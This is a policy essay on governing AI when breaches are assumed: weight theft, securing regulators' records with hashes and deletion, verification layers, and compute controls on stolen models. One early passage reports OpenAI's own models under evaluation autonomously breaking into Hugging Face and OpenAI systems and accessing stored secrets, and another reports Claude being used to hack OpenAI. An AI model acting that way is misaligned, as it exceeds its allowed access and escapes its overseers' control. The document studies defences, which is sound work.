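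This evidence on how easily methods could leak comes from expert judgement and published literature, and it doesn't include a count of actual leaks. Counting them would be difficult even with a company's full cooperation, because a rival that starts using a similar technique may have stolen the idea, hired someone who knew it, read it in a paper or thought of it independently. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods used to build a model.

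### AI models as intruders

Most evidence about the security of AI companies dates from a time when break-ins required skilled people. In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were testing OpenAI's security and reached its private code, as International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports. Code is one place where training methods are recorded, but access to it doesn't necessarily give access to the weights, which a company can isolate on separate machines. Still, a very small team got past the defences of a real AI laboratory.

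By July 2026, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models and datasets, without a person directing them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company found no tampering with the public models on the site. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents were its own models, which it had been evaluating. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and got into OpenAI's systems, where they accessed hundreds of stored secrets. A developer that assumes an intruder may already be on its network now has to consider that the intruder could be one of its own models.

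Encryption may also protect stolen material for less time than its owner expects. On December 2 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, and Faisal notes that adversaries already collect encrypted data, hoping to read it later.

### How strong a premise the evidence supports

The lack of a confirmed theft of leading weights is weak evidence that none has happened. A theft might go undetected, and an intelligence service that had a copy would have good reason to hide it. A company that discovered a theft might also keep quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors or inviting regulation. The Fireworks case shows that even a company that reports a break-in may not know at first what the intruders took.

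Chinese developers' reliance on distillation, however, suggests that they don't have the newest weights of Claude or GPT. If they did, they could run the model themselves and generate as many answers as they liked unobserved, so they would have little need to collect answers through a large number of accounts. This evidence is only suggestive, because a spy agency might keep a stolen model from commercial companies, and a company that had one might lack the chips to run it on that scale.

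If dozens of organisations can reach a restricted model, it seems reasonable to assume that somebody unauthorised will use it too, possibly within days. This assumption rests on one well-documented case, but the conditions behind that case are common, and criminals routinely steal access to commercial models. Distillation of models on public sale is already happening. Methods will probably spread too, though nobody has measured how fast.

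The evidence supports planning as if a capable state could steal model weights and the developer might not notice, but it does not show that the newest weights have already been stolen. A rule that depends on keeping a leading model from foreign intelligence services for several years will therefore probably fail, while one that only needs to keep it from criminals for a few months has a better chance. RAND's scale clearly separates these two kinds of attacker at level 3. That distinction will be harder to maintain if an AI model can do the work of a skilled team for a criminal group.

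## Logs and filings that an adversary may read or alter

Regulators can't check an AI company's conduct without records, and an adversary can steal any record they collect. In NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, Rose and colleagues describe the same problem inside an ordinary network. A zero trust system stores scans, traffic and metadata to evaluate later requests and help investigators reconstruct an attack. An intruder who reads this material learns how the network is laid out and which machines to try next. The tool that holds the access rules is just as useful to an intruder, because it shows which accounts can open the data they want. NIST recommends giving these stores the most restrictive access policies and letting only designated administrator accounts reach them.

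Stronger protection for stored records is sensible, but someone designing for a breach also has to ask what happens when that protection fails. Outsiders can then read a record (a loss of confidentiality) or change it without anyone noticing (a loss of integrity). Most measures that help with the first problem do little for the second.

### Two breaches at public bodies

The US cybersecurity agency CISA ran an online tool where chemical plants filed their security paperwork. Between January 23 and 26, 2024, intruders got into the tool through a flaw in Ivanti remote-access equipment. On January 19, CISA had ordered federal agencies to deal with flaws in the same equipment.

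CISA (2024) told the plants what the intruders might have reached. A plant's file could cover which dangerous chemicals it kept, how it stored them, where its managers thought security was weak, and what they planned to do about it. The tool also held details of people whom the government had screened for terrorist ties, 506,191 of them according to a Department of Homeland Security notice that Senator Charles Grassley attached to a letter. Fourteen months after the break-in, Grassley (2025) was still asking whether any of their data had been stolen.

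CISA had encrypted all of this with AES-256, a strong standard cipher, but copies of the keys were in the same environment as the data. CISA said the intruders' kind of access would not have let them see the keys. If so, the encryption protected the data, but only because the intruders got no further. With deeper access, they might have found both the encrypted data and the keys.

In April 2024 the department had no evidence of theft, but it admitted that CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence", because the old system gave its staff so little visibility. By June, CISA had finished investigating and had found no access beyond the Ivanti device. This finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because the system recorded little evidence that investigators could have found.

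An attacker stole data from the European Commission in March 2026. On March 19 the attacker obtained a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts through a compromised version of Trivy, a security tool, which the Commission had received as a normal software update. The Commission's security staff got their first alerts five days later. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, put the stolen data at about 91.7 gigabytes compressed, or 340 uncompressed. The data related to websites of up to 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service, 42 inside the Commission and at least 29 at other EU bodies. An extortion group called ShinyHunters posted it online on March 28.

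The confirmed contents include names, email addresses and 51,992 files of outgoing email, mostly automated notices. The account ran public websites, and the Commission reported no effect on its internal systems. Nothing in CERT-EU's findings suggests that the thieves took filings by AI companies. They also left the websites unaltered, so the breach compromised confidentiality but not integrity, even though the stolen key gave management rights over other accounts.

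Both bodies were exposed through someone else's product, and one of them is the agency that tells the rest of the US government how to protect itself. Neither case is direct evidence about AI regulators, but expecting an AI regulator to do better for ten or fifteen years running would be optimistic.

### What AI regulators now collect

In the European Union, the main filing is the Safety and Security Model Report, which a company sends to the Commission's AI Office before putting a model on the market. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*, it covers the model, its systemic risks, the measures against them, the company's justification for deployment and any external evaluation. Only companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice have to file this report. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points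 out that regulators will presume a signatory complies with the AI Act, which is a strong reason to sign.

Companies keep other documents themselves. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories keep documentation of each model for at least ten years after its release and give the AI Office the latest version on request. The Commission's power to demand information and access to models began on August 2, 2026. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies and that investigators may interview company staff.

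The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) places what the AI Office receives under the confidentiality rules of the AI Act. Article 78 of the Act requires authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary", to protect it, and to delete it as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose. European law therefore already contains two measures that follow from assuming a breach, limited collection and prompt deletion. Their effect depends largely on how officials apply them, because a model report is arguably useful for as long as anyone uses the model, and an official who worries about missing something will judge a lot of data necessary.

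The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers that build the largest models and have revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they secure unreleased weights. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model. They may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify each removal as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

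The state receives two kinds of confidential document: reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that a company uses internally, which are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. The governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) accepts both through a portal on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The office must limit the internal-use reports to staff who specifically need to know. The law also exempts both kinds of document from public records requests, but this doesn't protect them from intruders. Officials can forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies after considering the risks, and each recipient then has a copy to protect.

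Within a few years, California's office could hold the leading developers' own accounts of what might go wrong at their companies, which is uncomfortably similar to what CISA's tool held about chemical plants.

### Ways to hold less

The simplest measure is to collect less. A regulator may need to know that testers found twelve ways around a model's safeguards and that the company has closed ten, but it rarely needs the details of the attacks, which are what a thief would want. California's quarterly filing already works somewhat like this, since companies send summaries and keep the assessments.

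Collecting less data has drawbacks that may only appear after a breach. CISA had no authority to collect contact details for the people it screened, and didn't. When it wanted to warn half a million of them, it had to ask the chemical plants to notify them, voluntarily and without compensation.

*Deleting early* limits what a single break-in can yield. CISA's tool contained submissions going back to June 2007, and the screening they supported had stopped in July 2023, six months before the break-in. Had CISA deleted what it no longer needed, far fewer submissions would have been at risk. Deletion has to cover backups and forwarded copies too, and it doesn't stop an intruder who stays in the system from copying each filing as it arrives.

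With *inspection on site*, officials read documents at the company and take away only their conclusions. Article 78 contains a partial precedent. When police, immigration or asylum authorities are themselves the providers of certain high-risk AI systems, the technical documentation stays on their premises, and only regulators with the right security clearance may see it. Those regulators can still obtain a copy, however, which creates a second place from which the documents can leak. Inspection gives a thief fewer places to look, but the company's own copy remains exposed. It is also slow, because an office with a few dozen inspectors cannot read everything in person.

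Regulators can also split records between holders. A crude way is to split them by subject, much as segmentation divides a network, so that one office keeps the test results and another keeps the security plan. A stronger, cryptographic way is for the regulator to write the document as a string of ones and zeros, D, and draw a random string, R, of the same length. One office receives R and the other receives D XOR R, which is D with a bit flipped wherever R has a one. Either string on its own reveals nothing about the document except its length, but anyone with both can flip the bits back and read it. More elaborate schemes let any three of five holders restore the text, so it can still be recovered if one share is lost.

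Splitting a document between two offices protects it only if the same attack doesn't compromise both. If both offices install the same compromised update, as users of Trivy did, one attacker may get both halves. Somebody must also reassemble the document to read it, which puts the whole document on one machine.

The opposite course is to publish by default, so that there is nothing to steal. This suits a company's general framework and most test scores, but not a list of unfixed weaknesses. An earlier version of California's act would have made companies publish risk assessments for internally used models. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments replaced this requirement with confidential summaries to the state. The final act's stated reason is that such documents "may contain information that could threaten public safety".

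That is a reason both to keep the information from the public and not to gather it in one database. The breaches and statutes suggest a rough rule, though no legislature has adopted it. Regulators should publish whatever they could tolerate an adversary reading, and leave as much of the rest as possible where it already is. But a company can quietly rewrite a document that only it holds.

### Filing a hash instead of a document

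A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, and finding a pair by trial and error would take about 2^128 attempts.

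A company can therefore commit itself to a document without showing it to anyone. Suppose a developer has finished a 60-page safety test report, which records that its model refused 97% of requests for help with cyberattacks.

1. The company draws a long random number, r, attaches it to the report, d, and computes the commitment c = H(r, d), where H is the hash function. The random number matters because without it, a thief who suspected what a short or standardised report contained could hash each possible version and see which one matched.
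2. In March the company files c with the regulator, along with the date and the name of the model. The regulator publishes c. The company keeps the report and the random number.
3. In May an intruder copies the regulator's whole database. The intruder learns that a report exists, when the company filed its hash and which model it concerns, but not what it found.
4. In September somebody uses the model in a serious cyberattack. Investigators order the company to produce the report and the random number.
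5. They compute the hash again. If it matches c, the report is the one from March, down to the last character. If the company has since changed 97% to 79%, or deleted an awkward paragraph, it won't match.

The filing is also less vulnerable to future code-breaking than an encrypted copy would be. A thief who keeps an encrypted report can read it years later if somebody breaks the cipher. A 256-bit hash is too short to contain 60 pages, so no advance in mathematics will recover the report from it. An advance could, however, let a dishonest company construct two reports with the same hash. A regulator can guard against this by requiring hashes from two unrelated functions, or by having companies file hashes from a new function before the old one is broken.

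A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the report since March, but not that the report was true then. The company may have invented the 97%, run an easy test, or tested a different model from the one it released. It may also have filed hashes of two reports, one flattering and one frank, so that it could later produce whichever suited it. To prevent this, the regulator should accept only one hash per test and publish the list. A company can also claim to have lost the file. California's act requires companies to keep unredacted originals for five years. It doesn't require a hash, but adding one would reveal any changes to those originals.

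The greatest drawback is that a regulator who holds only hashes cannot see what the records contain. The method therefore helps to assign blame after an incident but gives no warning before it. It is better suited to the detailed evidence behind a filing than to the filing itself.

### Proving a fact about a hidden document

A zero-knowledge proof narrows this gap. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The usual example is proving to a friend who cannot tell red from green that two balls, one of each colour, are different. The friend holds one ball in each hand, puts both hands behind their back, swaps the balls or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who can see the colours always answers correctly, while someone bluffing about two identical balls has to guess and is right half the time. The chance of a bluffer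 guessing correctly for 20 rounds is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend is sure that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red.

Similarly, a developer could prove that the score in its hidden report is above 95%, or that the results came from running a particular program on particular hidden weights. The regulator would learn that the threshold was met and could check that the proof refers to the hash from March, while an intruder at the regulator would learn no more than that.

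Producing such a proof generally takes much more computing than doing the calculation itself, which is a serious obstacle for a large model. The proof also covers only the calculation, so a company could prove that its model passed a test even if the test was too easy.

### When the adversary changes the record

Once a company has published a report, nobody can harm it by leaking the report, but somebody can still forge or alter one. An intruder on a regulator's website could change a failed safety test to a pass, or post a false incident report in a competitor's name. A digital signature helps with both. The company signs the document with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. But an intruder who steals the private key can sign forgeries, so it is worth having several independent organisations keep copies of the published documents, or at least their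 hashes.

Logs are a more tempting target because a thief who has copied a model's weights would want to delete the entries that show it. Engineers can make this harder by chaining the entries together, with each new hash computed from the latest entry and the previous hash, so h₅₀₀ = H(h₄₉₉, entry 500). If an intruder deletes entry 500, every later hash will fail to match the log. An intruder with full control of the machine can recompute them all, so the developer should send the newest hash to an outside holder at short intervals, perhaps once a minute. The intruder can then rewrite only the last minute of entries without being detected. The outside holder sees only the hashes, which reveal nothing about the company's work.

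An attacker can make a log misleading without altering it, by arranging for the entries to be misleading when the system writes them. In the Commission's breach, the attacker created a new access key and attached it to an existing user to avoid detection. A log that worked correctly would then have attributed the attacker's activity to a legitimate user.

### Six independent sources of evidence

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) address the hardest case of this problem, in which rival states such as the United States and China agree on rules for AI and each expects the other to cheat. They call the party that must show compliance the Prover and the party that checks the Verifier. They consider only activity on the scale of thousands of advanced chips running for months.

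The Verifier has to establish that the Prover's account of its training and deployment is accurate, that the activity it describes obeys the rules, that its known data centres ran no other large jobs, and that it has no hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence, each of which could address all four points.

| Layer | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed certificates of what the chip ran | Chips are hard to secure and hard to replace |
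| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar readings | Imprecise, so small violations can hide |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A few loyal people may keep a secret |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the Prover's help | Hard for third parties to check |

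If a company (the Prover) claims that it trained a model on a certain dataset, its chips could sign a certificate that names the model, the code and the data. The Verifier could rerun random segments of the training on its own computers and check whether the results roughly match. Power meters would show whether the chips had worked harder than the declared job required. To pass off a false claim, the Prover would have to defeat the chips' signature, prepare data that survives the rerun, keep the power readings plausible, and stop everybody involved from talking. Each deception would also involve more people who could become whistleblowers.

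Suppose each of three layers would catch a given violation 60% of the time, and their failures are unrelated. All three miss it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so the Verifier catches it almost 94% of the time. But a cheat will choose the least protected of the four points. If only one layer can find hidden data centres, the cheat builds a hidden data centre, and the chance of detection falls to 60%. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a scheme by its weakest point. The 94% also depends on the failures being unrelated. If one chipmaker's flaw disables both the certificates and the Verifier's own computers, two of the layers fail together.

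The scheme must also work when the Prover suspects that the monitoring equipment is a spying device, or the Verifier suspects that the Prover has rigged it. Both sides would therefore agree on simple, open designs and take apart a random sample of the devices to check that they match. The analysis could happen in a room that neither side controls alone. The Verifier would supply the computers and guard them against tampering, while the Prover would guard the exits and monitor how much information leaves. The Prover's weights and data would go in, and perhaps only "pass" or "fail" would come out. This arrangement matters a great deal if breaches are likely, because the declarations would include model weights and training code, and a central archive of those would be a very attractive target.

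Much of this doesn't exist yet. At the chip layer, nobody has a complete method for identifying what a chip ran when its owner tries to disguise the job, and the existing security features have a poor record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The other technical layers still need ways to interpret intercepted traffic, tests that detect data designed to fool a rerun, better models of how much power a job should use, and tamper-proof enclosures. A limited version of the signed certificates is available as open-source software, and the UK AI Security Institute has run confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic in a pilot. Both are useful starts, but the pilot involved willing partners and didn't test the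 method against a hostile state.

The three layers that depend on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and it would be hard to keep that many people quiet. They expect this protection to weaken as AI models take over engineering work.

A domestic regulator does not need the full apparatus, but it can still check a company's filings against evidence the company did not write. Forging a power bill, a cloud provider's invoice and an interview with an engineer together is harder than forging a single PDF. The same evidence is relevant to how developers run their models as well as how they train them. It does not show whether the rule was worth complying with, since a company can be shown to have run every required test even if the tests measure the wrong thing.

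### Candour and thin records

A company that expects its filings to leak will presumably write them more guardedly. CISA asked chemical plants to report their own shortcomings, including inadequate training and resources. A manager who thought a terrorist or a plaintiff's lawyer might read the answers might well have left something out. California bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million, but vague statements are seldom false, and the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

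This objection is a good argument against publishing everything, and the California amendments suggest that legislators took it seriously. It is weaker against the other measures. Companies already have reason to expect leaks, whatever the law promises, and the CISA breach has made promises of confidentiality less credible. A frank assessment is probably safer in the company's own files, where inspectors can read it and a hash guards against later editing, than on a government server. Companies would still be somewhat less candid, knowing that investigators may one day read the document. Interviews and whistleblowers can supply part of what it omits. No study cited in this debate measures how much candour would be lost, so it would be wise to try confidential on-site review with a few companies before building a system around it.

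The other objection is that investigators need detailed logs, and usually learn only afterwards which details they needed. The Fireworks AI investigation took about a month to establish that intruders had reached customers' models. If the company had deleted its access logs after 30 days, the evidence might have disappeared before anyone knew to look for it. Investigators also can't detect slow theft without a long log history to compare it with.

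CISA had kept sixteen years of chemical plants' filings, more than it should have, but too few access records to say with confidence whether anybody had read them. Minimisation should apply mainly to *content*, such as security plans, prompts and personal details. Records of *access*, meaning who opened which file and when, take up little space and are what investigators ask for first. They can be kept for years under the tight restrictions NIST recommends, with their hashes stored elsewhere. Content can be deleted after weeks, provided that the first suspicion of a breach automatically suspends deletion. A regulator would still sometimes delete something important, and would have to weigh that loss against the filings that deletion had kept from thieves.

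## Controlling deployment scale and inference compute instead of secrecy

A government could try to control deployment scale, whoever holds a model's weights. How much work a stolen copy can do depends on how many chips run it and for how long, so a shortage of chips might limit what a thief does with it. Good records may show that somebody copied the weights, but they don't limit what the thief does next.

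*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for controlling computing power. Large installations draw so much electricity that they are hard to hide, governments can deny people chips, and engineers can count the operations chips perform. None of this is true of a copied file. But researchers developed these arguments mainly for training, which takes thousands of chips at once, whereas running a finished model can take far fewer.

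### Ord's case that stolen weights may lose value

Until about 2024, developers improved language models mostly by training larger ones on more text. Then OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, did better on hard problems when it used more computing power on each one. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord (2025) considers what would follow if most further growth in computing power went into this kind of inference. He cites research suggesting that a tenfold increase in inference on a task often helps as much as a three- to tenfold increase in training.

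Suppose training stays at about the scale of GPT-4 while the inference compute behind each answer grows a hundredfold. A thief who copied the weights would save only the cost of training. That cost falls by a factor of about four a year, so after two years the saving would be about a sixteenth as large. The thief would still have to pay for inference, which would cost far more than the training had if the thief operated at close to the scale of today's leading services.

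The thief could also run fewer copies of the model. Ord quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a leading model can then run millions of copies of it. If each copy needs a hundred times as much computing power, the same chips can run only 1% as many.

All this depends on training compute levelling off while inference compute grows, and only the growth in inference is clear. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey published in September, describes extra inference as the main way that leading models now gain capability. Whether training compute has levelled off is harder to check, because leading developers seldom disclose how much they use. Ord estimated that it grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024 and thought the growth had since slowed, but did not know whether it had stopped. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos in April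 2026 is indirect evidence that new weights still matter, because withholding the model would have achieved little if customers could have got the same abilities by running an older one for longer.

Developers may also spend the extra inference during training, which would make stolen weights more valuable. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Its neural network played 25,000 games against itself with the help of a search through thousands of possible continuations, and the developers then trained the network to predict what the slow search would choose. Repeating this many times put the benefit of the search into the weights. Someone who stole such a model would get that benefit without paying for the training, though they would still have to pay to run the model. Ord expects developers to use extra inference in both training and deployment, so it is too early to say that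 stolen weights are losing their value.

### How many chips a thief would need

As an illustration, suppose a model uses 200 billion of its parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) for each token (a word or part of a word). It needs about two operations per parameter, or 4 × 10^11 operations per token. A chip that delivers 10^14 useful operations a second then produces 250 tokens a second. If an AI agent works at 50 tokens a second, one chip can run five agents. A million agents need 200,000 chips, and a hundred agents need 20.

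An Nvidia H100 costs roughly $30,000, so the 200,000-chip fleet would cost $6 billion and the 20-chip fleet $600,000. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts. The larger fleet's chips would draw up to 140 megawatts, which its owner would have trouble hiding. The smaller fleet's chips would draw up to 14 kilowatts, about as much as two home car chargers.

The results are sensitive to how much computing power each agent needs:

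| Computing power per agent | A million agents | A hundred agents |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth as much | 20,000 chips | 2 chips |
| As in the example | 200,000 chips | 20 chips |
| A hundred times as much | 20 million chips | 2,000 chips |

Memory sets a minimum, however, because the chips must hold the whole model even if each token uses only some of its parameters. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. The thief might therefore need about that many chips to run even one agent, unless they compressed the model.

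Controls on scale therefore matter most for misuse that needs scale, such as defrauding millions of people in individual conversations, monitoring a whole population's messages or automating a large research programme. They barely affect someone who wants a few software exploits or advice on a pathogen. The exploits that Mythos wrote overnight for Anthropic's engineers presumably took fewer than a million agents. Even a hundred agents running all day at 50 tokens a second would produce 432 million tokens.

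The smuggling case that Gomes cites involved $160 million worth of chips. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, enough for some 27,000 agents. This is far short of a million agents, but it could have supplied hundreds of small groups with 20 chips each.

If Ord's scenario fully came true, the bottom row of the table would apply. A hundred agents would need 2,000 chips, which cost $60 million and would be harder to get unnoticed. Scale controls would then restrain some targeted misuse too.

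### Checking customers, chips and workloads

A thief without chips can rent them. Know-your-customer rules like those for banks would require cloud providers to find out who their large customers are, who owns and runs them, and why they want the computing power. Ansari's hardware survey describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer can get around this by splitting the work among several providers, unless the providers compare records. If the threshold were 1,000 chips, someone who wanted to run the million agents undetected would have to maintain more than 200 accounts under false identities. A hundred agents would need far too few chips to reach the threshold.

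People who own their chips don't need a cloud provider. For them, a registry could record who holds each advanced chip and where, and location checks could test whether the entry was still true. In the ping-based method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer.

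A chip's reply to a location ping is only as trustworthy as the private key that signs it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, for instance by having another machine answer from the right place. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, still recommends ping-based checks, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, as the most robust practical method. CSET expects the cost to be "feasible but non-trivial" and the main benefits to be leads for investigators and higher costs for smugglers. It also thinks the method's serious shortcomings have received too little attention. A location check also doesn't reveal what a chip is running, so a thief running a stolen model on legally bought chips in a permitted country would pass.

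Cloud providers already record which chips each customer uses, for how long, and with how much power and network capacity, because they need this for billing. Regulators could require them to report totals. AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon measure use more finely by counting the tokens in each request, including those a model uses for reasoning. But they can't count the tokens processed by a stolen copy running elsewhere.

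Workload monitoring is meant to identify what job a group of chips is running from signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, although nobody has systematically tested them against people who disguise their work. Even 95% accuracy may be too low. If 10 of 10,000 jobs were illicit and a classifier were right 95% of the time about both illicit and innocent jobs, it would catch nine or ten of the illicit ones but also flag about 500 innocent ones. Misuse of a stolen model would be harder to detect than training. Scher and Thiergart expect a model answering questions about sports to look very similar, from the outside, to the same model answering questions about cybersecurity.

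Electricity meters are a cruder check. Training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, while the 20 chips in the example would use at most 336.

A chip could also carry its own meter. In a design by Petrie, thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip hold an allowance that falls as the chip computes, and the chip needs a signed licence to continue. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add about half a percent to an H100's 80 billion. Another design puts a separate, sealed processor between the chip and the outside world. This would be easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but it would be a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. Ansari cites estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and that enough chips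 would have them four years after that.

Some proposed hardware limits would not stop a thief from running stolen weights, because they are meant to prevent large training runs while still letting people use models. Scher and Thiergart favor a proposal to give a group of chips, 128 for example, fast connections to one another and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry text but not the much larger volume of data needed to train across many groups. By the example's figures, one group could run 640 agents.

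### Which adversaries the controls would stop

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, using the documentation of four large providers as of May 2026. Fifteen rely on technology that at least one of the providers already sells. Two need perhaps two or three more years of work, two need five to ten years of research, and one is only an idea. However, Ansari's top rating means only that a commercial product exists. It does not measure whether the product would withstand an attacker.

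Ansari therefore also rates the measures against adversaries at three levels of capability, the highest being a state. The adversary may be a model's developer, its user, its deployer (whoever runs it for others) or someone who fine-tunes it. Ansari rates 13 of the 20 measures as adequate against a user with few resources, and three as adequate against a state-level user.

Someone who steals weights is a deployer, and often a fine-tuner as well, so these figures for users are too optimistic. Nine measures are adequate against a weak deployer, two against a moderately capable one, and none against a state. Seventeen are inadequate against a state because it can run the model in its own data centres, where no provider meters, filters or limits it. Ansari rates the other three as partial: running the model in a trusted execution environment that certifies what it is doing, cryptographically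 signing an agent's actions, and rate limits. Rate limits get partial credit because a deployer still needs somebody's platform to reach commercial scale, but that seems generous when the deployer is a government using a stolen model for its own purposes.

The readiness ratings in this table come from Ansari's two surveys, and the last column applies them to a stolen model.

| Control | Readiness | What it would miss |
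|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Deployable | Chips the thief owns |
| Developers' token counts and rate limits | Deployable | Copies running anywhere else |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Work split among providers |
| Workload classification from power and network data | Deployable if operators cooperate | Disguised jobs |
| Power monitoring | Deployable for rough detection | Small sites |
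| Meters on the chip | Needs research | Chips already sold |

These ratings are mostly one engineer's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 inference measures, agreed on five, and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two. But the weakness against states doesn't depend on small differences in the ratings, because controls run by a provider don't work when there is no provider.

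### Current law

The compute thresholds in current law concern training. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. Ansari found that neither imposed any duty tied to the amount of inference.

Ord expects inference to undermine such thresholds. As a rule of thumb, he counts each tenfold increase in inference as 0.7 orders of magnitude of extra training. A model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference would gain 2.8 orders of magnitude and perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27. Many techniques stop helping well before that point, though developers are steadily extending them. Adding inference to the threshold would be awkward because the same model could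 be above it for one user and below it for another, so the law would no longer sort models into dangerous and safe ones.

Two rules in the Biden order would have affected inference indirectly. One provided for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. The other required reports on computing clusters with fast internal networks and a capacity above 10^20 operations a second. An H100's theoretical peak is about 10^15 operations a second, so a cluster would have needed about 100,000 of them to reach that threshold. In the example, a cluster just under the threshold could run almost half a million agents.

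Export law comes closer to controlling scale, since the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule covers chips for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Two members of the House had introduced the Cloud Security Act in June because export controls restricted chip sales but not rentals, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, which helps only if they look for it.

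The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would add location checks for advanced chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips that are exported, or transferred within a foreign country, so that officials can tell whether somebody has diverted them. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than surprise inspections, so a smuggler could move the chips before the inspectors came.

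Besides inspections, the bill would accept location pings or attestations by companies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A smuggler would presumably be willing to sign a false attestation. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. In November, Congress was considering adding the bill to the annual defence bill. The tracking bill would not cover chips that a foreign owner already has and never moves.

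### Cheaper inference and scattered chips

A thief will need fewer chips each year. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three a year, and that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Together, these cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of almost four each year. After two years, matching the larger fleet in the example would cost as much as 13,000 of today's chips, and matching the smaller one would cost little more than a single chip.

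This probably exaggerates the gain from a stolen model, because the estimate for algorithms applies to training new models and the stolen one is already trained. However, the thief can use better software to run it, compress it, or distil it into a smaller model. Ansari believes the cost of getting a given capability from inference is falling even faster than the cost of training for it.

A fixed threshold would therefore catch less misuse every year, and regulators who kept lowering it would have to watch more and more machines. Eventually they would reach consumer hardware, which Scher and Thiergart think no authority could realistically control. They add that controls on data-centre chips could still help if consumer machines ran the model much more slowly. Whoever has the most chips will probably still have the best models, so a stolen model may face better defences as it ages.

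Capable open-weight models also limit this approach. A chip meter would work as well on a downloaded model as on a stolen one, but if a good enough model runs on a few machines in an office, neither secrecy nor a limit on scale will restrain its user.

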